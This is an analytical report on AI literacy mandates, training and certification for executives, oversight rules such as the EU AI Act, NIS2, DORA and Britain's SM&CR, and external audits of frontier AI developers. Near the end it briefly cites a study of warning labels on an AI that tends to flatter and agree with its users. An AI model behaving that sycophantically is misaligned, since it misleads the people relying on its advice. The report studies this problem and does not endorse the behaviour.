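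The code made no significant difference in any situation, for students or for professionals. McNamara and colleagues based their method on an earlier study of business students, which had also found no effect. However, several other studies outside computing had found that people who saw a code made fewer unethical choices. In a statement from NC State (2018), the researchers' university, Emerson Murphy-Hill said he still thought it admirable for the ACM to maintain its code.

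One situation resembled the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which engineers wrote software that made diesel cars run cleanly only during official tests. Of the professionals who had seen the code of ethics, 21 of 49 said they would write software to evade a test, as did 21 of the 56 who had not seen it. Two in five of these experienced developers chose this option, which is more worrying than the code's failure to dissuade them, though choosing it on a questionnaire is not the same as doing it.

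With about 50 professionals in each group, the experiment could reliably detect only effects of roughly 27 percentage points or more, so it could easily have missed the effect of a code that changed one decision in ten. The comparison group had also heard that the company cared about ethics, so the experiment tested what a written code adds to that message.

Knowing a real story seemed to matter more. Nineteen students mentioned the Volkswagen scandal afterwards, and none of them had agreed to write the cheating software, compared with 12 of the other 44. Students who follow the news may be more conscientious, so knowing the story may not have caused the difference. But it would be inexpensive to test whether executives who have studied a real AI disaster make different choices from those who have read a list of principles.

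Reading a code once is also much less preparation than the exam study that seemed to reduce misconduct among new investment advisers. The result is evidence against codes that people accept with a click when they register for an exam, but it is much weaker evidence about norms that people learn over months or that a professional body enforces.

### Would newer models change the results?

Most of these studies used AI that is now well out of date, or no real AI at all.

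| Study | Participants | AI they used | Did it compare people with and without training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pakistani trial of flawed advice | 44 doctors | GPT-4o, with errors added | No, all had taken the course |
| Goh and colleagues | 50 doctors | GPT-4 | No |
| Horowitz and Kahn | 9,000 adults | Simulated | No, only people with more or less AI background |
| Kahn and colleagues | 236 cadets, 702 members of the public | Simulated | Yes, but not at random |
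| Fernandes and colleagues | 698 adults in two studies | GPT-4o | No, only people who rated their own AI literacy differently |
| McNamara and colleagues | 168 students and developers | None | Yes, at random, but with a code and not a course |

Newer models would probably change the findings on self-assessment. If a model solved 19 of the 20 logic problems, the same people, with their estimate of about 17, would look underconfident. The findings on wrong advice depend less on the model, because researchers chose the errors themselves. We can't infer from a better model's lower error rate how people will react to the mistakes it still makes.

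An AI that makes fewer mistakes can cause much less harm in total. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), the AI was wrong in 120 of the 5,264 cases (2.3%) where it assisted a pathologist. The trial found that pathologists made the diagnosis worse by adopting the AI's error in only 12 cases.

The opposing worry is that reliable machines make people careless. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people made more errors of this kind when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. Suppose one AI is wrong in 10% of cases and its user catches 60% of the errors, while a better AI is wrong in 2% of cases and its user, who checks less carefully, catches only 20%. Errors then get through in 4% of cases with the first AI and 1.6% with the second. The better AI is much safer overall, but its user is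 a much weaker safeguard. Training that user to check carefully is hard because the AI is usually right, which reinforces the habit of not checking.

### From a single answer to a release

Someone who is good at catching wrong answers from an AI may not be good at questioning a summary of its answers. A doctor who catches a wrong answer from ChatGPT can compare it with the patient's details and what she knows, while the head of products sees a summary of hundreds of answers, perhaps none of which she could judge herself.

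The two tasks would overlap if she used AI to read the test report. The AI's summary might describe the Spanish results as excellent and cite the line showing 40 right answers out of 40. The figures wouldn't prove that, but they would appear to support it, and the 46 doctors were worst at resisting bad advice in such cases. If she accepted the summary, her mistake would affect every Spanish-speaking patient who used the chatbot.

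An executive can also take a week, ask a statistician and demand more tests, whereas the participants in the aircraft task had seconds and the doctors had about 12 minutes per case. Training might help her more than it helped the doctors if it taught her when to do those things. But no doctor in the trials had promised a customer a launch date, and a course could easily achieve less under that pressure at work than it would in an experiment.

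## What do AI literacy laws and leader-training rules require, and what can they achieve?

Lawmakers have made rules on AI literacy and leader training without waiting for better evidence on AI courses. The European Union requires organisations that build or use AI to support their staff's AI literacy, meaning the skills and understanding needed to use or oversee AI with awareness of its benefits and risks. Since July 2026, the law has stated that nobody has to reach a particular level. Several other training rules, mostly on cybersecurity, apply to boards and public officials. None of these rules requires leaders to pass an exam. They can ensure that some training happens, and they give courts and regulators a requirement to cite after an accident. But trials of short courses suggest that such rules will rarely change a safety decision by themselves.

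### The original duty

Article 4 of the EU's AI Act has applied since 2 February 2025. It covers providers, which develop AI systems and put them on the market, and deployers, which use AI systems in their work. The original wording, reproduced in Prighter's online copy of the law, *Chapter 1 (Art. 1 — 4)*, required both to act to ensure, "to their best extent, a sufficient level of AI literacy" among their staff and others who operated or used AI for them. They had to consider what those people already knew, where they would use the system, and whom it would affect.

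The duty was very broad, applying both to a hospital with a diagnostic system and to a shop that used a chatbot to write advertisements. The European Commission's *AI Literacy*, a set of questions and answers, confirms that a company whose employees use ChatGPT for advertising text should tell them about risks such as hallucination, a model's tendency to make things up.

The wording was also vague. It combined a standard of effort ("to their best extent") with a standard of result ("a sufficient level"), and nobody defined "sufficient". In a position paper on behalf of European AI companies, EAIF (2025) complained that the article had caused severe uncertainty about whom it covered and how to comply, and asked the EU to remove or clarify it.

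### The 2025 proposal and the 2026 law

The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (November 2025) would have ended companies' AI literacy duty. Instead, the Commission and national governments would have had to encourage companies to provide AI literacy, for example by offering courses and information. The Commission argued that one rule for every kind of organisation did not work and placed an extra burden on small companies.

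The evidence that the duty did not work was thin. The duty had applied for only nine months, and national authorities could not enforce it until August 2026. The Commission relied on what companies and other interested parties told it, and many of them complained that they didn't know what the law required. Their confusion was a good reason to clarify the duty, but it didn't show that staff had learned nothing. The Commission did not measure whether staff knew more about AI or made fewer mistakes.

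The Commission also did not carry out an impact assessment, because it considered its amendments technical. AK Europa (2026), which represents Austrian workers' interests in Brussels, rejected that argument for the whole package. The objection seems right for Article 4, because moving a duty from companies to governments changes who has to act. But the original duty had no impact assessment either, since the EU's legislators added it while negotiating the AI Act. The EU therefore created the duty, and then nearly abolished it, without estimating its effect on safety.

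The European Parliament opposed the change. In March 2026 it proposed a duty to "support" AI literacy, and the final law uses almost the same wording, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which came into force on 27 July, providers and deployers "shall take measures to support the development of AI literacy of their staff" and of others who operate or use AI for them. The article adds that this "does not require providers or deployers to guarantee any specific level of AI literacy" for any individual.

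Companies therefore still have a legal duty, and descriptions of the amendment based on the November proposal are wrong about this. A company that ran a sensible course in 2025 probably met the old requirement and meets the new one.

The change in wording matters when training fails. Suppose the health company gives its product team a half-day course, and a quiz a month later shows that most of them still think 40 clean answers in Spanish prove the chatbot safe. Under the original wording, an authority could have argued that the company had not ensured a sufficient level of AI literacy, although the company could have replied that it did its best. Under the new wording, which sets something close to a process requirement, the authority would have to show that the course itself was a poor choice.

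### Does Article 4 reach the people who decide?

According to the regulation's preamble, AI literacy should help people "make informed decisions regarding the deployment of AI systems". The head of products makes such decisions, but the duty concerns staff and other people "dealing with the operation and use of AI systems", and she may never operate the chatbot herself. The European Commission interprets the article as covering anyone in the organisation who deals directly with an AI system. It is unclear whether approving a launch counts as dealing directly with a system, and even less clear whether the duty covers outside directors, who are not usually staff.

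*AI literacy* (2025), a post on the law firm blog Data Protection Report, argues that people who check an AI's work need more literacy because they have to understand the systems they oversee. The argument applies at least as strongly to someone who can stop a launch.

A detailed proposal for carrying out Article 4 shows how easily executives can be overlooked. Interface's *An operational framework for AI literacy in the workplace* (2026), a policy brief, sorts people into three tiers by how they interact with AI, regardless of seniority. Everyone gets general awareness training. People who need AI for their job also learn the limits of their particular systems and how to check the results. People who operate or oversee high-risk systems, a legal category that includes tools for recruitment and credit scoring, also need an assessment of their competence.

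Under this scheme, a pharmacist who used the chatbot every day would be in the middle tier. The head of products could be in the lowest, because she relies on reports about the chatbot rather than the chatbot itself. The brief already places people who buy high-risk tools in the top tier, so it could easily do the same for people who release them.

The AI Act has a stronger training rule for high-risk systems. Under Article 26, a deployer must assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and a company that doesn't can face a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover. Unlike an exam, this rule covers a person's power to act. But it mainly applies to overseeing a system already in use, not deciding whether to release it. The 2026 amendment postponed the rule to December 2027 for most high-risk systems and to August 2028 for those built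 into regulated products.

### What counts as compliance, and what follows from failure

A company doesn't need a certificate to comply with Article 4. The European Commission took that position even under the stricter original wording, and said companies could keep their own records and did not have to measure what employees knew. It did expect companies to explain what AI is and which systems they use, and to adapt the training to the risks and to each person's background. It said that asking staff to read the systems' instructions might not be enough.

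Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, gives similar advice on the new wording. In *AI literacy*, it tells companies they do not need outside certification, standardised courses or an AI officer. It recommends training in stages, from basic concepts to the specific risks of a person's role, and regular checks on whether the training met its goals.

An AIGP certificate therefore has no special status under Article 4. A company can point to the certificate as evidence that it took a measure, but it can also point to a workshop run by its own engineers. The workshop may well be more useful if it draws on the company's own test reports.

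The Commission has also collected more than 40 examples of organisations' AI literacy practices. According to the European Commission's *AI talent, skills and literacy*, the Commission checks that contributions are transparent and reliable but does not evaluate them, and a company that copies one can't assume it complies with the law. The collection may give a training manager ideas, but it doesn't show which practices work.

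Penalties for breaching Article 4 of the AI Act are uncertain. Cabral (2025) points out that the Act's list of fines does not cover such breaches, so authorities would have to rely on other powers. The European Commission says countries can set penalties in their own laws, and expects a penalty to be more likely if poor training led to an incident. A company could therefore be fined for a breach in one country but not in another.

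A victim may also sue, but only under national law, because the AI Act gives no right to compensation. The Bundesnetzagentur warns that a lack of AI literacy may count as a breach of a duty of care, especially if harm results, so it recommends keeping good records.

Article 4 is therefore likely to matter most after something has gone wrong. If a patient took a dangerous combination of drugs because the chatbot gave no warning, her lawyer could ask what training the company had given the people responsible. A company with no training records would look worse than one with certificates, even if the certified managers had learned nothing.

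### Rules for boards and public officials

The EU's NIS2 directive on cybersecurity places duties directly on the leaders of organisations in sectors such as energy, transport and health. Under Article 20, members of management bodies must approve and oversee security measures, and take training that enables them to identify risks and judge how the organisation manages them. The directive does not set a number of hours or require an exam, and each EU country has to turn it into national law.

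The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, insurers and other financial firms in the EU since January 2025. Article 5 requires members of the management body to keep up enough knowledge and skill to understand the firm's technology risks, including through regular training. This is more demanding than a duty to attend a course, because a director who has taken one may still know too little.

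New York's Department of Financial Services has a similar rule. Since November 2024, the board of a financial firm it regulates must understand cybersecurity well enough to oversee it, though the board may use advisers. The department has told firms that this understanding should include AI-related risks. Allowing advisers makes the rule practical for small firms, but as expert directors told Lowry and colleagues in interviews, a board without expertise can't easily judge the consultants it hires.

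In 2022 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates public companies, proposed a disclosure rule instead of a training requirement. Companies would have had to reveal whether any director had cybersecurity expertise, and relevant work, a degree or a certification could have counted as evidence. The SEC dropped the idea in 2023, concluding that directors with broad experience of risk and strategy can often oversee security without being specialists. Companies must still describe the expertise of the managers who handle cybersecurity.

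Texas has gone furthest on AI training for public officials. A 2025 law added AI to the annual security training that the state already required of many public employees and officials, who must take a state-certified course. In local governments, the requirement covers people who have access to the computer system and use a computer for at least a quarter of their duties. A mayor who signs a contract for an AI system but rarely uses a computer could therefore be exempt.

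The US federal government has no general AI training requirement for private companies. According to Interface, a 2025 executive order promotes AI literacy through schools, teacher training and apprenticeships but does not require employers to take part. NIST, the US standards agency, recommends in its voluntary risk framework that organisations give staff risk training suited to their duties.

An April 2025 White House memorandum told federal agencies to train the people who operate high-impact AI, and a 2022 law created AI training for federal staff who buy technology and other goods. The law requires officials to count participants and collect their feedback, but not to find out whether participants buy safer systems.

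Other countries have focused on voluntary programmes or schools. Britain aims to train 10 million workers in AI by 2030, and people who complete its short online courses earn a government-backed digital badge. According to Interface, schools in China must teach AI, and the EU is the only region with binding AI literacy duties for organisations across the economy.

| Rule | Who must learn | What | Test | If they fail to comply |
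|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 4 (EU) | Staff and others who operate or use AI | AI literacy suited to the person and the system | None | No fine in the Act; national penalties possible |
| AI Act, Article 26 (EU, from December 2027) | People who oversee high-risk AI | How to oversee that system | None specified | Fine of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover |
| NIS2, Article 20 (EU) | Members of management bodies in covered sectors | How to identify and assess cybersecurity risks | None specified | Depends on national law |
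| DORA, Article 5 (EU) | Members of financial firms' management bodies | Technology risk | None specified | Action by financial supervisors |
| New York cybersecurity rule | Boards of regulated financial firms | Enough about cybersecurity to oversee it | None; advisers allowed | Action by the state, including fines |
| SEC proposal (dropped in 2023) | Nobody; companies would have disclosed expertise | Cybersecurity | None | Would have been a disclosure breach |
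| Texas training law | Many public employees and officials | AI and cybersecurity | State-certified course, no exam in the law | Possible loss of computer access and state grants |

### Would these rules improve decisions?

One of the main ways a credential can help is by showing who is likely to perform worse. In medicine, for example, exam scores identified doctors whose patients were more likely to die. These rules require everyone to attend a course but not to pass an exam, so they can't help in this way. They can improve decisions only by teaching people something or making them more careful.

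Texas's annual course most resembles the California hospital system's annual security course, and staff who had just taken the hospital course were no better than others at resisting fake phishing emails. A state-certified AI course might be better, but an annual course for people in very different jobs is unlikely to teach a mayor how to question a supplier's test results.

NIS2 may do a little more, because many directors are new to cybersecurity, and newcomers were the ones who learned most from both the investment advisers' exam and the US military's security certifications. A few hours of training could give directors the vocabulary to follow a briefing, but probably not the ability to notice what it leaves out, which the expert directors thought took years to develop.

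The DORA and New York rules rightly require understanding, not just attendance. But Germany's similar rule for bank supervisory boards changed little, partly because its standard was vague, and the requirement for "sufficient" knowledge is just as vague. DORA would have more effect if supervisors interviewed directors and asked them to explain, for example, what the firm would do if its main cloud provider failed.

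Investors would have learned from the SEC's proposed disclosures which boards had an expert, but not which companies were safer, since the evidence on whether expert directors make companies safer is mixed. Companies could also have presented a director with a certificate as an expert, just as they could a director who had spent 20 years running security teams. But the disclosures would have given researchers much better data on directors' expertise than they have now.

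Article 4 is the hardest to judge because it leaves so much to each company. One company could have its product managers practise on past test reports and discuss when they would have postponed the launch, while another could show everyone the same 40-minute video. The law asks companies to take account of the context, but both could plausibly claim to comply, and a busy company will often choose the video.

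Interface advises against certifying AI literacy yet. It cites a 2024 review, which found that the validated tests of AI literacy were designed for students and the general public. A certificate based on tests like these could become a formality and give untested courses official approval. Interface wants researchers to develop a reliable measure for workplaces first. That seems right for an official certificate, but companies can already give managers a flawed test report before and after a course and see whether they handle it better.

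### Cost, uptake and missing evaluations

The best available figures on the cost of Article 4 come from the Commission, which used them to argue for removing the duty. In September 2025 it surveyed companies that had signed its AI Pact, a voluntary scheme for complying early with the AI Act, and received 44 responses. Just over half of the companies that answered the question reported extra costs because the requirement was unclear, even though they were already training staff. About 36% put the extra cost at up to €10,000 a year, and 17% at up to €50,000.

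Large companies were over-represented, so the Commission assumed a much lower average of up to €1,000 per company. It multiplied this by the roughly 222,750 EU companies with at least ten employees that used AI, to get a total of up to €223 million a year. That was between half and three-quarters of the €297 million to €433 million it expected its whole package of amendments to save. Interface cites official statistics showing that 20% of companies with at least ten employees used AI in 2025, up from 13.5% in 2024, so the same method would now give about €330 million.

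These totals are rough because the €1,000 is an assumption. They also leave out the benefits. At €1,000 per company, the duty would pay for itself if it prevented one €100,000 loss a year for every 100 companies, but nobody has studied whether it does.

Spending €1,000 to meet the duty may also buy little training. For a company with 50 employees, that is €20 each, which might pay for an hour of video but not for a workshop on the company's own systems.

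There appears to be no published count of how many companies have trained their staff because of Article 4, or of how many have trained the people who approve AI systems. National authorities have been able to enforce the article only since August 2026, so there is almost no enforcement record. There also don't seem to be any published evaluations of whether the board-training rules in NIS2, DORA or New York have reduced security incidents.

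### Is a weak duty worth having?

The strongest reason for a mandate is that companies may spend too little on training without one. For example, a health company pays for its managers' training, but patients suffer most of the harm if those managers misjudge a chatbot. A legal minimum raises spending at companies that would otherwise do nothing. It also helps employees who already want training, because a compliance manager can more easily ask for a budget when the law requires it.

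A training duty also gives regulators a way to act after an incident. In January 2025, New York fined PayPal $2 million under its cybersecurity regulation after a change to the company's systems exposed customers' Social Security numbers. The state found, among other things, that PayPal had not properly trained the people who made the change. The case concerned staff, not the board, but it suggests that regulators can enforce a general training duty when training is plainly missing.

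However, a mandate can direct money to the wrong safeguard. In the phishing trial at a large company, a short warning on suspicious emails worked far better than a training page. If the health company can afford either an AI course for its managers or another 400 test questions in Spanish, the questions would probably protect patients more, but a training mandate would still require the company to pay for the course.

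The new Article 4 is also weak enough to create false assurance. A board that is told 98% of staff have completed AI training may ask fewer questions about the company's chatbot. But the few firms with dangerous systems and poor judgement can report the same completion rate as other firms.

The AI literacy duty seems worth keeping as a cheap minimum, provided nobody treats compliance as evidence of safety. Authorities could get more from it without changing the law, because Article 4 already requires training to suit the person and the context. After an incident, an authority could ask who approved the release and whether that person's training had covered how to read a report like the one they approved.

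## How much can AI governance rest on certified decision-makers?

AI literacy laws require companies to train people but rarely specify who is accountable for a particular release. A stricter system would make a named and qualified person responsible for each dangerous decision. Britain has had a similar system in finance since 2016. Its regulators now propose to drop the certificates that firms issue for about 139,000 people but keep senior managers personally accountable. AI governance could reasonably copy that accountability, but a manager can stop a dangerous release only if she knows about the danger and has the power to act.

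### Ways to make one person responsible

A law could require a certified AI officer to sign off every release of a risky system. The health company could not launch its chatbot until someone with, say, ISACA's risk credential had approved it. But the company would choose the officer, pay her and decide whether to keep her, so it could look for a certificate holder who tends to approve releases. Other managers might check less carefully if they knew that someone else had to sign.

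Under a fit-and-proper test, a regulator decides whether a person may hold a senior job, based on qualities such as honesty and competence. The test can keep out a chief executive with a record of fraud, but it is much less useful for predicting how an honest one will weigh three missed drug warnings against a promised launch date. Germany's financial regulator has rejected very few bank directors under a similar test.

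Managers can be held personally liable without being certified. A regulator or court can punish a manager who failed to take reasonable care, which gives her a motive to find out what she doesn't know. The usual objections are that managers will protect themselves with paperwork and that good candidates will stay away. British financial firms report that some candidates, especially Americans, do stay away.

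### Licensed engineers

Sharma (2025), in *AI's Hippocratic Oath*, proposes licensing the engineers who build commercial AI products, not the executives who release them. Engineers would need standardised training and proof of competence, would have to follow technical and ethical rules, and could lose their livelihood for careless work.

Sharma's main example is the rush to build AI tools for COVID-19. Developers built, tested and deployed some within four weeks, and a review of 62 diagnostic and prognostic models found none fit for clinical use. Sharma blames a race between companies that rewards speed. She thinks governments lack the expertise to regulate the details of AI engineering and that lawsuits rarely succeed, so she would focus on the people who make the design choices.

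A federal board would decide what counts as AI engineering, set standards, and investigate complaints. Its members would include engineers and lay people. Academic researchers and open-source contributors who don't sell to the public would not need a licence.

Sharma's licensing scheme would also let a patient sue an engineer for malpractice. American courts have refused to hold computer professionals to a professional standard of care, because no licensing law or enforceable code binds them. The records required by the scheme's standards would help the patient find the decision that went wrong. An engineer who had followed the standards could cite them in his defence, or when an employer told him to violate them.

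Bryan Choi, another legal scholar, doubts that a professional standard suits AI engineers, because the field is young and its members don't agree on standards. Sharma replies that licensing would force the field to mature. She seems right that a board could ban practices that everyone knows are bad, such as the basic testing errors in the COVID tools. But a board can't test people on knowledge that nobody has yet, and some of the hardest release decisions depend on such knowledge.

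Sharma takes professional protectionism more seriously than any other objection. Professions can set low standards, fail to enforce them, or keep newcomers out for no good reason. In the United States, cosmetologists need on average ten times as many days of training as emergency medical technicians. Sharma would fund the board properly, open its disciplinary process to the public, appoint as many non-practising members as practising ones, and perhaps let a separate agency enforce the rules. These remedies depend on a government that she considers short of expertise and vulnerable to capture by industry.

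According to Fordham University, where Sharma teaches, a policy adviser mentioned the proposal at a US Senate subcommittee hearing. TIME's *AI Engineers Need Their Own Hippocratic Oath. Here’s What It Should Say* suggests a gentler version, a "Hinton Oath" that young engineers would swear as doctors do. An oath without a board to enforce it seems weak, since showing software developers a code of ethics made no measurable difference to their choices.

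Licensed engineers could still help the person who approves a release. The head of products depends on her test team's report, and an engineer who could lose his licence for hiding the missed drug warnings would have a strong reason to include them.

### Britain's regime for financial managers

Britain introduced the Senior Managers and Certification Regime for banks in 2016, after the financial crisis, and extended it to most regulated financial firms by 2021. Two regulators run it. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) oversees how firms treat customers and markets, and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, oversees the financial soundness of banks and insurers.

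Each year, the firm itself assesses whether an employee is fit and proper and issues the regime's certificate, which has little in common with an exam-based one like the AIGP.

| Group | Who checks them | What the 2026 reforms would change |
|---|---|---|
| Senior managers | The regulator, before appointment | For some jobs, the firm would only notify the regulator |
| Certified staff, whose work could seriously harm the firm or its customers | The firm, every year | No more formal certificates, though firms would still have to check competence and suitability |
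| Most other staff | The firm, under basic conduct rules | Firms would report fewer disciplinary cases |

A firm applying for approval of a senior manager must submit a statement of her responsibilities and update it when her job changes. After a failure, the regulator can use the statement to see who was responsible for the area that failed. If the health company had to file one, its head of products could not claim afterwards that the Spanish answers were the translation team's problem.

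A lawyer quoted by GRIP, a compliance news service, describes approval as two personal promises to the FCA, to have integrity and to be competent. If something goes wrong, the regulator asks whether the manager took "reasonable steps". Doyle Clayton, a law firm, explains that the phrase is deliberately flexible and covers what the manager did to avoid the breach and to manage it afterwards. The firm advises managers to be clear about their remit, be actively involved in their area, and keep evidence. The first two could make a manager more careful, but managers can easily collect evidence for its own sake.

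Regulators have punished few people under the regime. Sheen reports in *SM&CR sparks just one enforcement action in nearly five years* that the FCA had opened 34 investigations in that time, only one of which had led to successful enforcement. More cases may be on the way. The law firm Latham & Watkins notes that six of the FCA's 23 current cases concern only individuals. It adds that the regulators say the regime has worked better as a deterrent than as a source of fines. That may be true, but the number of fines would be just as low if managers had concluded that the FCA rarely acts.

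### What the official reviews found

The UK government asked for views on the regime in 2025 and received 58 responses, mostly from firms and trade bodies. Its *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2026) reports that a large majority favoured removing the certificate requirement from the law. Firms with many certified staff described thousands of assessments a year with little benefit, and several respondents called the certificate a formality that added little to what firms already had on file. A small minority thought the requirement encouraged people below the top level to take responsibility.

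The government concluded that several of the regime's requirements don't improve conduct. It based this on ten years' experience and the opinions of people who work under the rules, many of whom would save money if the rules were removed. It reported no comparison of misconduct before and after the regime began, or between firms with and without certified staff. The complaint that the certificate is a formality is still believable, because a firm that assesses its own employees has little reason to fail them.

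In April 2026 the FCA made small changes, such as accepting criminal records checks for six months instead of three. The regulators opened consultations on larger changes on 22 October. EconoTimes' *UK Regulators Propose Ending Certification for About 139,000 People* (2026) reports the FCA's estimate that firms would save £229.9 million a year, about 53% of what the regime costs them. The FCA admits that it could end up with less information and fewer ways to prevent harm, which would raise risk, but points to firms' continuing duties and senior managers' accountability as safeguards.

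The Bank of England's *Regulators unveil plans to simplify Senior Manager and Certification Regime* (2026) presents the changes as support for growth. The changes depend on a bill that had passed the Lords and was in the Commons in late November, according to the UK Parliament's *Financial Services and Markets Bill [HL]* (2026). The FCA hopes to put the new rules into effect in the second half of 2027.

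The plan to replace approval with notification for some senior jobs matters more for AI than the end of the certificates. Law360's *FCA Senior Manager Reforms Could Open Door To Bad Apples* reports lawyers' warnings about who might be appointed. Another risk is that a firm could quickly replace a manager who refuses a launch with one who will allow it, which it can't do when a regulator must approve each appointment. The FCA decided 94.7% of applications within two months in its latest figures, but that is still a long time for a company that has promised its customers a launch date.

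Simmons & Simmons' *SMCR+ View* (2026) summarises the Mills Review, a July 2026 study of AI in retail finance published by the FCA. None of the responses to the review called for a different model of accountability, but the review found the regime under strain where an AI system acts by itself within set limits while people monitor it. In such cases it may be clear which manager is accountable, yet hard for her to show that anyone had meaningful control, and therefore that she took reasonable steps. The review calls on regulators to explain what reasonable steps mean here.

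### What a signatory needs besides knowledge

A hypothetical example shows how little a better-informed signatory may achieve alone. Suppose ten of a company's next 100 releases are dangerous. The test team reports the danger in 60% of those cases, and the signatory understands 70% of the reports. When she understands a report, she objects despite commercial pressure 80% of the time, and the company accepts 75% of her objections. On average, she stops about 2.5 of the ten dangerous releases.

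| Change | Dangerous releases stopped, out of 10 |
|---|---|
| None | 2.5 |
| A perfect course, so she understands every report | 3.6 |
| Outside testers, so she hears of 90% of dangers | 3.8 |
| Her decision is final | 3.4 |
| All three together | 7.2 |

The course is useful, but about six of the ten dangerous releases still reach the public. Training the signatory helps more at a company where the other conditions are already in place.

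The first thing a certified executive needs is information that the people she oversees have not filtered. Security chiefs' own estimates suggest that reports to superiors often make things look better than they are, so she could commission some tests herself or let testers report problems to her directly.

Independence from commercial targets is harder to arrange, because almost every executive's pay depends on the company's success. The company could at least stop tying the signatory's bonus to the launch date and have her report to the board instead of the sales director. It could also make her objection binding unless the board overrules it in writing, which would give her real power and leave a record of who accepted the risk.

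A developer can also settle part of the release decision in advance. Illinois, California and New York require large developers of frontier AI, the most advanced general-purpose models, to publish and follow a safety framework. DLA Piper (2026) describes these frameworks as documented protocols for managing catastrophic risks. If a framework specifies which test results rule out a release, the person approving it has less to argue about as the launch date approaches. But the developer writes its own framework and can rewrite it. Under the Illinois law, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), it must review the framework every year and publish any material change, with its reasons, within 30 days. The duties the law firms list cover frameworks, reports and audits, but not the qualifications of the person who approves a release.

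Anthropic's risk report of February 2026 is an example of the information a signatory can have. One section assessed the catastrophic risk from its model Claude Opus 4.6 automating research and development, and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed that section. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists what METR saw, including five passages missing from the public version, a draft of Anthropic's internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR revised its review to cover changes it expected Anthropic to make to the public report (METR, 2026). A signatory who reads both documents can see the weak points in the company's argument better than she could from a summary by the team that built the model, and she doesn't need a certificate to benefit from them.

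### Checking the organisation

Illinois will require outside audits of frontier AI developers with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, each must hire an independent auditor every year from 1 January 2028, or from 90 days after it first qualifies, if that is later. Latham & Watkins notes that neither California nor New York has an equivalent rule.

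According to MS Law Group, the auditors must check whether the developer follows its own framework, whether its internal controls work, and whether there are any material gaps. They may not have any financial interest in the developer, according to the software distributor Carahsoft, and the developer must publish a summary and a redacted report within 30 days. Cooley (2026) sees a shift from requiring companies to document how they manage risk to requiring them to show that their processes work.

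An audit can find problems that managers' credentials don't reveal. Every manager at a company may hold an AI certificate while the company skips the tests in its own framework, and an auditor who asks for the test logs will notice. The audit can also reveal that the person who signed off on releases did so without the results she was supposed to see.

But an auditor who checks compliance with a framework can pass a company whose framework is weak. The audit also comes only once a year, perhaps months after a dangerous release. The penalties are small for companies of this size. A first violation costs at most $1 million, which is 0.2% of revenue even for a developer that barely meets the threshold, though the publicity may hurt more.

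The auditors also need to be competent. According to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*, the AI safety community has about a year and a half to build the expertise the law requires. Credentials may be more useful for auditors than for executives, because an auditor does similar work many times and can compare her findings with colleagues', so an exam has a more clearly defined job to prepare her for. Medicine's experience also suggests that a demanding exam could help developers and regulators weed out weak candidates.

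Some companies have given outside evaluators access without waiting for the law to require it. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's, and compared them to examiners who work inside a bank. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November OpenAI announced agreements with four outside assessors, including METR, who publish independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays. These evaluators can investigate a problem while the company is still deciding what to do, which an annual auditor usually can't. But the companies offered this access and set its terms, whereas the Illinois audits will be compulsory.

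Audits and accountable managers work best together. An auditor can report that a company ignored its framework, but someone inside the company has to hold back the next release. If no manager is responsible for that decision, everyone can agree with the auditor and leave the correction to someone else.

### Labels and false assurance

A company that employs certified decision-makers will probably want to advertise it. A patient who opens the medicines chatbot might see a badge reading "approved by a certified AI officer" and be less careful about checking its answers with her pharmacist. Experiments on labels give some idea of whether she would.

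*Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025), a paper on AI labelling, cites one study in which trust labels made people trust an AI system more and another that found no such effect. One proposed explanation is a "trust tipping point", where labels affect trust most when people find a system moderately trustworthy, and little when they already trust it or have dismissed it. If that is right, a badge would most influence the patient who is unsure about the chatbot, whose doubts would otherwise send her to the pharmacist.

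People's stated trust may not match their behaviour. *Formal verification for robo-advisors* (2025) studied certificates for software that gives investment advice. Its full title is a question about whether these certificates are irrelevant to users' stated trust yet decisive for how they invest. A company that surveyed its patients could therefore find no change in trust and miss a change in behaviour.

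Warnings can show the opposite pattern. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) randomly assigned 2,610 people to see no label or one of three labels on an AI that tends to agree with its users. A plain notice that they were dealing with an AI made no detectable difference. Labels that disclosed the flattery reduced people's trust slightly. The largest effect was on moral trust, where the average person who saw the label gave a lower rating than about 57% of those who saw none (50% would mean no difference). But the labels had little effect on how far people followed the AI's advice.

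The email warnings in the phishing trial worked much better than the AI label, perhaps because each warning concerned a single message, while the label described a whole system. A decision-maker's certificate is even more general, since it describes a person the user will never meet. The health company could help its patients more by having the chatbot show a warning whenever a question involves two drugs that it has not tested together.

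False assurance is probably a bigger danger on the board than among patients, since only the directors can ask for the test results.

### Who writes the syllabus, and how quickly it goes out of date

If the law required certified decision-makers, whoever wrote the exam would gain considerable power over safety decisions. The people who know most about frontier AI work for the companies that build it, so an examining body would have to consult them. They would naturally describe what their own companies already do as good practice. Training providers would prefer a syllabus that is easy to teach and mark, with many definitions and few test reports that are hard to interpret. The exam could therefore end up testing the wrong things even if both groups acted in good faith.

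Sharma's argument for letting practitioners take part anyway is that engineers are more likely to follow standards they helped to write. A sensible compromise would let companies suggest exam questions but have people who sell neither AI nor courses choose the final ones and set the pass mark. The examiners could include accident investigators and doctors who have treated people harmed by AI advice.

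Keeping the exam up to date would be harder. One edition of the American manual for diagnosing mental disorders, Sharma's model for a good professional standard, took six years to produce, while parts of AI governance change in weeks. A candidate who learned the EU's AI literacy duty in June 2026 was out of date by the end of July, when the new wording came into force, but their certificate was still valid.

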